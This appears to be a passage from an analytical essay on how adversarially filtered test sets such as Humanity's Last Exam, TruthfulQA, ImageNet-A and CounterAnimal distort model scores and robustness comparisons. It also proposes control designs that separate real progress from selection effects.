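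Scores on SimpleQA seem to have risen fairly slowly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) selected and corrected 1,000 of its questions. The best model tested on this set, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6, compared with 44.8 for o1-preview on the original test. The F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. The two sets of questions differ, so the 11-point gap is only a rough guide to progress. A slower rise would make sense, because a mild filter doesn't force initial scores down to near zero.

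#### Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Before submitting a question, an expert had to test it on the panel of six language models. Questions with images were tested on only four of the models, because o1-mini and o1-preview couldn't process images.

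About three quarters of the questions require a written answer, and every model had to get these wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's appendix allows one model to be right, in case of a lucky guess, but its main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. If one of four models solves a five-option question with an image, the question passes the appendix's rule but fails the main text's, because the panel's accuracy is 25% and chance is 20%.

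Question writers could also revise a question and try again. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the writer to change details such as the number of options. This made the process adversarial collection, with a panel of models as the reference model. The team logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

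### TruthfulQA and its unfiltered questions

Designers can check what a filter did by also including unfiltered questions, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did in an earlier test, *TruthfulQA*. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The researchers tested one group of questions on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and removed those it answered correctly every time, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on GPT-3.

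The main result was that larger models were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a medium-sized GPT-3 answered that the mirror would shatter, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at imitating text from the web, including its superstitions.

The filter alone could have made the largest GPT-3 score lower than its smaller versions, because it removed questions that the largest got right but kept questions that only the smaller versions got right. The unfiltered questions provide a control. If the largest GPT-3 did worse only on the filtered questions, the filter would be the likely cause. If it did worse on the unfiltered questions too, the filter could not be the whole explanation.

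The 380 questions are an imperfect control because Lin and colleagues wrote them after seeing which questions GPT-3 failed, and may have aimed them at its weaknesses too. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of deleting questions GPT-3 answered correctly, but not the effect of what the writers had learned from its failures.

The filter was also fairly mild. With instructions that encouraged truthful answers, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of all 817 questions, the best score of any model in the main comparison. It must therefore have been truthful on at least 21% of the filtered questions, even if it was truthful on every unfiltered one.

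Three other checks suggest that the filter did not create the trend:

- Lin and colleagues did not filter against GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, but its largest version was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.
- Rewording the questions did not substantially change the scores. If GPT-3 had failed because of odd phrasing, rewording should have helped.
- When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

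GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J learned from similar text, so they could still share weaknesses that have nothing to do with popular misconceptions.

### How much a vote costs

Li measured how much a panel member's own vote lowers its score by building thousands of artificial panels from stored results. Some of these results came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Its designers made a harder version by keeping tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved, and Li applied the same rule with randomly chosen panels. He replaced either the member being scored or a different member with the same outside model, then compared the scored member's results in the two cases. He also applied MMLU-Pro's rule to MMLU questions.

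| Questions | Panel size | Cost of a member's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

On BigCodeBench, doubling the size of the panel roughly halved the cost. On MMLU, the cost fell more slowly.

However, a larger panel doesn't remove the penalty on related models. Li compared panels of eight that had four models from one family with panels that had only one. He then scored members of that family that were on neither panel, using their answers to a reworded version of the tasks. Relative to similar models from other families, they did 0.66 points worse on the questions chosen by the panels with four family members (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). He detected the effect in six of seven families.

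This matters because real panels often draw heavily on one developer or model family. Half of MMLU-Pro's panel came from the Llama 2 family, and OpenAI made four of the six models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam and all of those used for SimpleQA. Li's result suggests that filtering against a developer's models slightly penalizes its other models, though his panels used a less strict rule than Humanity's Last Exam did.

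#### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

Li also looked for these effects in MMLU-Pro, a published test. He matched the question text and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions remain in it. Stored MMLU results were available for five of the eight panel models, and these five scored 1.68 points lower on the remaining questions than outside models of similar overall accuracy (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). The stored answers were not the ones used in the vote, so chance errors in that vote can't fully explain the gap.

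Llama-2-13b accounted for most of the penalty, losing 5.36 points. Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each, and Yi-6B gained 1.06. Without Llama-2-13b, the average penalty would be about 0.8 points. Li found a similar average penalty of 1.57 points on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have more answer options, but it was not unusual there, since about 14% of comparable groups of outside models showed a penalty at least as large.

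### Which rankings changed

Li then compared how 75 models ranked on all the MMLU questions with how they ranked on the questions that survived filtering. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order. In random sets with the same number of questions per subject, only 16 to 39 pairs did.

Most of these changes involved models that were close to guessing. The 31 outside models that scored below 40% on the full question set scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, where chance is 25%, so the differences between them are mostly noise. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range of 1 to 8 for random sets. After allowing for sampling error, Li could not establish a true reversal for any pair among the 75 models.

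Reversals did appear when he added 79 models that other developers had built from members of the panel. He established 36 reversals, and in every one the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

Some of the reordering could occur on any harder set of questions, so Li drew new comparison sets that matched the surviving questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer.

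| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Changed order | Changed in matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside models | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| Two outside models, both at or above 30% | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an outside model | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

Difficulty explains some of the reordering among outside models but very little among the Llama-2-7b descendants. The cause is uncertain because the remaining questions passed both the panel filter and the later expert review, and the release doesn't show which step removed each of the others. The matched sets were also slightly easier than the real one.

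Filtering against the panel had little effect on the order of models that score well above chance, because the panel was so weak. The harder version of BigCodeBench doesn't clearly distort the order of models either. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 changed order, within the range of 615 to 975 for random sets of the same size.

Filtering rules that don't depend on any model can also affect comparisons between models. Li studied WN18RR, which tests how well models predict relationships between word meanings. The rules used to build it left out 63% of the eligible meanings. Restoring them as possible answers reversed one of 15 comparisons between models. The reversal disappeared under a different measure of accuracy, and also when Li adjusted for how rare the restored meanings were.

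### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam since its release

The table combines Phan and colleagues' early results with later ones. The Grok 4 figure comes from *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, and the last two figures come from Zhai and colleagues' study of the exam's answer key.

| Model | Model released | On the panel? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | 2024 | No | 3.0% |
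| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | 2024 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | No | 13.4% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | about 25.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 39.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini answered only the questions without images. Excluding the image questions made little difference to the scores of the other early models. Developers have released stronger models since February 2026, so the best current scores are probably higher.

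#### Why the panel did not score zero

Every panel model had failed on nearly all of these questions, yet o1 got 8% of them right. Phan and colleagues attributed this to randomness, since a model can give a different answer when asked again or guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. This is regression to the mean. They chose to leave such questions in and warned that small changes near zero "are not strongly indicative of progress".

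Guessing can matter when scores are this low. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so random guesses on those would earn up to about 5% on the whole test. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that.

#### How much was selection?

Selection explains much of the low starting point, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts did not lead to a submitted question. If at least one of the six models was right in each of those, the panel's average accuracy over all attempts was at least about 14%, and probably far higher because several models would often have been right together. The same models averaged about 5% on the finished exam. The early scores therefore don't measure these models' accuracy on expert questions in general.

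Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 were not on the panel, but they scored about the same as GPT-4o and o1, which were. Being on the panel therefore does not fully explain the low scores. The questions were hard for most models of that time, as one would expect if models share many of their mistakes.

Wrong answers in the exam also held scores down, as Zhai and colleagues' corrections showed.

#### How much was progress?

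The later rise is much harder to explain by selection. Newer models faced largely the same questions as the early ones. They could have gained from randomness and from being outside the panel, but Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantages and still scored below 9%. To reach 40%, a model must solve many questions that the whole panel failed.

The results by subject also point to real improvement. On questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. If o3-mini had gained only from being outside the panel, its lead should have appeared in most subjects. Instead, it was concentrated in two:

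| Subject | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Computer science and AI | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Humanities | 8.8% | 5.2% |

According to *ReThinker*, mathematics makes up 45% of these questions, so it accounts for about 5 of the 5.6 points in o3-mini's lead. This suggests that o3-mini was better at mathematical reasoning, not just different from the models on the panel.

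Selection makes the progress look larger in percentage points. Scores rose by 32 points between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 13,000 questions that the panel failed make up about 19% of all attempts. If the exam is representative of those questions, a 32-point rise on them adds about 6 points to accuracy over the whole pool. The total gain on the pool could be larger, because o1 had not solved every question that some member of the panel solved.

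The share of wrong answers fell from 92% for o1 to about 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, a reduction of roughly a third. That is substantial progress on difficult questions, but the fivefold increase in accuracy overstates it. Testing old and new models on a random sample of the rejected questions would show how much they had improved on expert questions more generally.

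## What a score on a filtered set shows about robustness

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ImageNet-A exposes weaknesses other tests miss, and that researchers can use it to check whether a technique makes a classifier more robust. But a model's score on a filtered set can also rise because it has become more accurate in general or makes different mistakes from the reference model.

### What robustness techniques did for a ResNet-50

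Hendrycks and colleagues changed the training or design of a ResNet-50 and measured the effect on ImageNet-A. Their baseline was a newly trained network that they had not used in the filtering.

| Change | What it does | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images with tiny malicious changes | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | Gives training images the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
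| AugMix | Mixes several altered versions of an image | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Hides random parts of training images | 4.4% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one training image onto another | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | Trains first on about ten times as many images | 11.41% |
| Res2Net blocks | Changes the network's design | 14.59% |

Some of these techniques, including style transfer, greatly improve accuracy on artificially damaged images, such as blurred ones. But on ImageNet-A, style transfer increased the number of correctly classified images by only about ten out of 7,500, which is well within sampling error. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A reveals faults in such techniques, and that better network designs are a more promising route to robustness.

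Unfiltered tests support the first conclusion, so a filtered set wasn't needed to reach it. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on damaged images and on real shifts. The correlation was 0.02 for ImageNet-A and only 0.25 for the unfiltered ImageNet-V2. It was 0.60 for one set of video frames, so these techniques may help with some real shifts.

Taori and colleagues' collection includes four adversarially trained ResNet-50s, but their ImageNet-A scores can't show whether the training made them more or less robust. All four scored between 48% and 62% on ImageNet, far to the left of the knee, where almost every network scores close to zero on ImageNet-A. AlexNet, for example, scores 56.5% on ImageNet and 1.8% on ImageNet-A.

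### Gains that come from ordinary accuracy

Several of the techniques also raise accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Just above the knee, even a small rise in ImageNet accuracy brings a large gain on ImageNet-A. The next table compares each modified ResNet-50 with a network of similar ImageNet accuracy that used no robustness technique. The ImageNet accuracies come from Taori and colleagues, and the ImageNet-A accuracies come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

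| Modified ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Ordinary network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 77.1% | 4.4% | ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 4.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 3.8% | ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 4.8% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 6.6% | ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 4.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 7.3% | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 6.1% |

CutMix gained 5.1 points over the baseline, but ResNet-152 gained 3.9 just by having more layers. Most of CutMix's gain is therefore to be expected from its higher ImageNet accuracy. Mixup is the only technique in the table with a clear lead over its ordinary counterpart, and that lead is less than 2 points. The two studies may have used different trained copies of some networks, so differences of about a point mean little.

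The result for ImageNet-21K pretraining looks similar. Taori and colleagues tested a comparable ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet-21K, that scored 80.4% on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNeXt-101 scores 79.3% on ImageNet and 10.2% on ImageNet-A, so an ImageNet-A score of 11.4% is unremarkable for a network about a point more accurate on ImageNet. Res2Net is harder to judge because Taori and colleagues did not test it.

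### Effective robustness with a bent baseline

Effective robustness is meant to remove the influence of ordinary accuracy by subtracting the score that the usual trend predicts. On a filtered set, the result depends heavily on the shape of the assumed trend.

The following calculation uses logit axes and two possible baselines. One is a straight line from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B7, which scored 38.1% on ImageNet-A in Li and colleagues' cropping study. The other has two straight pieces that meet at ResNet-50, as in Taori and colleagues' baseline.

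| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness, one line | Effective robustness, two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.2% | −5.8 | −0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.2% | −12.2 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 7.3% | −11.9 | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 10.2% | −10.7 | +3.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% | 38.1% | 0 | 0 |

Fitting a single straight line to the curved accuracy trend makes every network near the knee look fragile and makes AlexNet look 12 points more robust than ResNet-50. It also makes CutMix seem to do almost nothing for effective robustness, although CutMix more than triples ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

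The two-piece baseline removes most of this error. It gives CutMix a value of 2.1 points, but it gives the ordinary ResNeXt-101 a higher one, so this isn't evidence that CutMix improves robustness. To the right of ResNet-50, the true curve still bends slightly, so two straight pieces can't follow it exactly. Comparing a network with ordinary networks of nearly the same accuracy, as in the previous table, avoids this problem.

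### Gains that come from making different mistakes

A baseline with exactly the right shape would still not correct for a model's similarity to the reference model. If two networks are equally accurate on the candidate pool, the one whose mistakes are less like the reference model's will score higher on the filtered set, even if it is no more robust.

Lowering a network's correlation with the reference network can raise its filtered accuracy as much as the training techniques do. In the bell-curve model of difficulty, with 50% accuracy on the pool and a margin of half a standard deviation for near misses, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.8 raises filtered accuracy from about 4% to about 10% without changing accuracy on the pool.

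Mixup and CutMix train networks on images that ordinary training doesn't include, which could easily change the mistakes the networks make. This might explain Mixup's lead of almost 2 points over ResNeXt-50. Testing this would require measuring how often a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup and an ordinary one fail on the same unfiltered images.

### CLIP and ResNet-101

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) made the best-known robustness comparison involving ImageNet-A in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's image-text model CLIP. They compared CLIP, used without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

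| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary web photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new copy of ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
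| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.2% | 74.5 |

Radford and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that CLIP is much more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks. CLIP's largest lead is on ImageNet-A, where the comparison is also least fair. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the reference model, ResNet-50, and was trained on the same images, while CLIP has a different design and different training data. The ResNet-101 in this comparison also has almost exactly ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, which puts it at the knee of the accuracy trend, where ordinary networks still score close to zero on ImageNet-A.

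Selection alone can produce a large gap between two such models. From Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' measurements, we can calculate that ALIGN, an image-text model similar to CLIP, would score about 30 points higher than a retrained ResNet-50 on the ordinary ImageNet photographs that another ResNet-50 got wrong, although ALIGN and the retrained ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. ImageNet-A used a stricter filter, so we can't just subtract 30 from CLIP's 74.5-point lead, but selection could account for a large part of it.

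The size of the lead also depends on which ImageNet network CLIP is compared with. CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A would fall from about 74 points to 39 if the comparison were with EfficientNet-B7, which is about 8 points more accurate on ImageNet. The same change would reduce CLIP's lead on ImageNet-V2 by only about 9 points, because ordinary networks gain about 1.1 points there for each point they gain on ImageNet.

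#### Averages that include ImageNet-A

Researchers often summarise robustness as an average over several shifted sets. CLIP's average lead on the five shifted sets in the table is 41.2 points, and it is still 32.9 points without ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contributes 36% of the total lead, compared with 20% if the lead were the same on all five sets.

Other conclusions are more sensitive to whether a filtered set is included. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that ordinary ImageNet networks typically lose more than half of their accuracy on shifted sets. On the five sets in the table, ResNet-101 averages 32.5%, which is 43% of its ImageNet accuracy. Removing ImageNet-A, the filtered set, hardly changes CLIP's average but raises ResNet-101's to 40.0%, or 52% of its ImageNet accuracy, so ResNet-101 loses more than half of its accuracy only when ImageNet-A is included.

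ImageNet-A can also determine which of two closely matched models has the higher average. PE L scores 9.4 points higher on it than DFN-H+, another image-text model, and this gap alone adds 1.9 points to PE L's lead in the average over five sets. DFN-H+ would need an average lead of about 2.4 points on the other four sets to match PE L. It leads by 0.4 on ImageNet-V2. Reporting each set separately avoids this problem, as does reporting the average with and without ImageNet-A.

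### A test set selected against CLIP

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that most robustness tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet networks and may therefore overstate CLIP's robustness. Wang, Lin and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the photographs for their own test set, CounterAnimal.

They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They measured how accurately the CLIP model recognised each animal against each background. If accuracy differed by more than 5 points, they put the photographs with the best background in an "easy" group and those with the worst in a "hard" group. For polar bears, the model scored 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The finished set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926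 hard ones.

This selection is much milder than ImageNet-A's, because it keeps or drops whole groups of photographs and the reference model still gets 37% of the hard ones right. But the 5-point threshold is low enough that chance alone could often produce a difference of that size in a typical group of about 150 photographs, though it couldn't produce the reference model's overall drop of 30 points.

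Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models generally lost more accuracy between the easy and hard groups than ImageNet networks did. But the two models that Radford and colleagues compared both lost between 13 and 14 points. Their version of CLIP fell from 86.4% to 73.1%, and a ResNet-101 fell from 81.8% to 68.2%. CLIP's lead on the hard group was only about 5 points, compared with 74.5 on ImageNet-A.

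But CounterAnimal has the same problem as ImageNet-A in reverse, because here CLIP models resemble the reference model and ImageNet networks don't. The next table shows how much this affects scores. All the models in it except the reference model scored about 73% on the easy group. "ViT-B/32" and "ViT-B/16" are network designs, and LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of captioned web images.

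| Model | Shared with the reference model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, trained on ImageNet | Neither training data nor design | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | Type of training only | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | Similar data | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | Same data | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | Same design, similar data | 72.9% | 48.7% |
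| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | It is the reference model | 67.1% | 37.0% |

The more a model has in common with the reference model, the worse it does on the hard group. A ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet does about as well as other ImageNet networks of similar accuracy, so the ViT-B/32 design alone doesn't lower the score. Wang and colleagues were aware of the problem and left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they studied the effects of model size and training data.

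Similarity to the reference model doesn't fully explain these results. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on a different, carefully filtered dataset and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet both scored 85.0% on the easy group, but on the hard group the CLIP model scored 70.6% and the ImageNet model 75.0%. CLIP models may therefore have a separate weakness on these photographs that lowers their accuracy by perhaps a few points.

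#### Is the background to blame?

Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's losses to spurious cues in the background, and CLIP does rely on backgrounds to some extent. The Waterbirds test places cut-out birds on pictures of land or water, and doesn't use any model's mistakes to choose the images. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land.

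Later studies give reason to doubt that backgrounds explain most of the gap on CounterAnimal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that separates the animal from its background, and the gaps for two strong models stayed at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced CLIP's errors more to unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar animals than to backgrounds. Photographs of polar bears on grass may differ from those on snow in all of these ways.

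A model's robustness score also depends on which weakness the test set targets. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, but worse at handling ambiguous category names, such as "crane", and text that appears in images. No single test set can therefore rank the two kinds of model on robustness in general.

### CLIP's gains on unfiltered sets

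CLIP also does much better than ResNet-101 on test sets that were not filtered using a ResNet-50, leading by 35 points on sketches and 40 on ObjectNet. This is good evidence that unfair selection does not explain all of its advantage on filtered sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had the highest effective robustness on all seven of Taori and colleagues' real shifts, six of which are unfiltered. The CLIP models were no better than ordinary networks on artificially damaged images.

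CLIP has a real advantage on many shifts, even when ImageNet-A is excluded from the evidence. We can't infer from the unfiltered sets how large its advantage on ImageNet-A would be without selection, because each set measures a different shift. Among the unfiltered sets in the table, CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 ranges from 6 to 51 points.

The advantage seems to come from CLIP's training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs and the text that had accompanied them online. These models roughly followed the same trends as ordinary classifiers on five shifted sets, including ImageNet-A, so learning from captions was not enough to make them robust.

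The result on sketches suggests that more varied training images help a model recognise unfamiliar pictures. The same result on ImageNet-A has another possible explanation. A model trained on the same photographs as the reference model may also learn to make the same mistakes, and one trained on different photographs may avoid them without being more robust overall.

Wang and colleagues raise a further doubt, which also applies to the unfiltered sets. They cite research suggesting that CLIP's huge training data already covers much of what these test sets contain. If so, sketches are a distribution shift for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP.

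### Controls that separate robustness from selection

#### An unfiltered sample of the pool

The designers of a filtered set could put aside a random sample of the candidate pool before filtering and check its labels as carefully as those of the filtered set. The change in a model's accuracy from ImageNet to this sample would show the effect of the new source, and the further change from the sample to the filtered set would show the effect of the filter.

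A sample of the deleted examples would also work, because accuracy on the whole pool is a weighted average:

pool accuracy = k × filtered accuracy + (1 − k) × accuracy on deleted examples

The share of the pool that survives the filter, k, was about 11% for the dragonfly photographs filtered with ResNet-50. If this were typical of ImageNet-A, CLIP's lead of 74.5 points on the surviving images would add only 0.11 × 74.5 = 8.2 points to its lead on the whole pool.

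ResNet-101 probably does better than CLIP on the deleted photographs, because ResNet-50 recognised most of them. There are no published scores for these photographs, but suppose ResNet-101 scored 97% on them and CLIP scored 90%. ResNet-101's accuracy on the whole pool would then be 86.6% and CLIP's 88.6%. CLIP's lead of 74.5 points on the filtered set is thus compatible with a lead of 2 points on the pool.

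Designers must choose the sample before they know which examples the reference model fails. The unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA are a weaker control because their writers already knew what kinds of questions the reference model failed.

#### A second set filtered against another model

Designers could also filter the same pool twice, with two very different reference models, A and B. In this invented example, retrained copies of both models take both tests:

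| | Set filtered against A | Set filtered against B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 10% | 25% |
| Copy of B | 30% | 10% |

B's copy leads A's copy by 20 points on the set filtered against A and trails by 15 on the set filtered against B. If filtering lowers each copy's accuracy by the same amount on the set filtered against its original, B's real lead is the average of +20 and −15, or 2.5 points. The drop in accuracy from resembling the reference model is half the difference between them, or 17.5 points. Someone who saw only the set filtered against A would think B was far better.

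This design identifies the penalty without unfiltered examples. It can't show how accurate the models are on the pool, and the calculation fails if one filter is much stricter than the other. ImageNet-A and CounterAnimal are therefore not a proper pair, although CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 is much smaller on the set selected against CLIP, as we would expect from the penalty. Phang and colleagues' experiment with 18 reference models on the same text data comes closer to this design.

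#### Fresh runs of the reference model

The reference model's own score should come from new runs. This means retraining a classifier or, for a language model whose answers vary, asking the questions again.

Retraining the reference model shows how much of its low score came from chance in the run used for filtering. Chance accounted for only about 2 points on ImageNet-A but 11 to 20 on AdversarialQA. The retrained model is still penalized for weaknesses that recur in every training run, so researchers also need one of the other controls.

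### Uses that don't depend on the size of the gap

Filtered sets are an efficient way to find failures. Without one, someone studying how ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies would have to look through about nine downloaded photographs for each one that passes the filter. Researchers can then crop or enlarge the filtered photographs, or change their backgrounds, to test what went wrong. The set doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the filter removed the photographs the model classified correctly.

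Filtered sets can also reveal weaknesses that several models share. If a model that wasn't used for filtering does well on unfiltered examples from the same pool but fails on most of the filtered ones, and the labels are right, its mistakes overlap with the reference model's. Researchers can check for shared weaknesses without a filter. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted images by how strongly they showed a category's usual spurious cues and measured how much accuracy 89 models lost when the cues were weak. Models tended to lose the most on the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

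Scores on a filtered set are easiest to compare between models whose mistakes are about equally similar to the reference model's. Researchers can measure this similarity beforehand on ordinary images. On ImageNet, DenseNet-121's errors correlate with a ResNet-50's almost as strongly as a retrained ResNet-50's do, so comparing DenseNet-121 with the retrained copy on ImageNet-A is reasonably fair. Comparing either with ALIGN isn't, because ALIGN's correlation is only about half as high. Two image-text models with similar correlations would be a better match. However, models that are equally similar to ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs may not be equally similar to it on the unusual ones in ImageNet-A.
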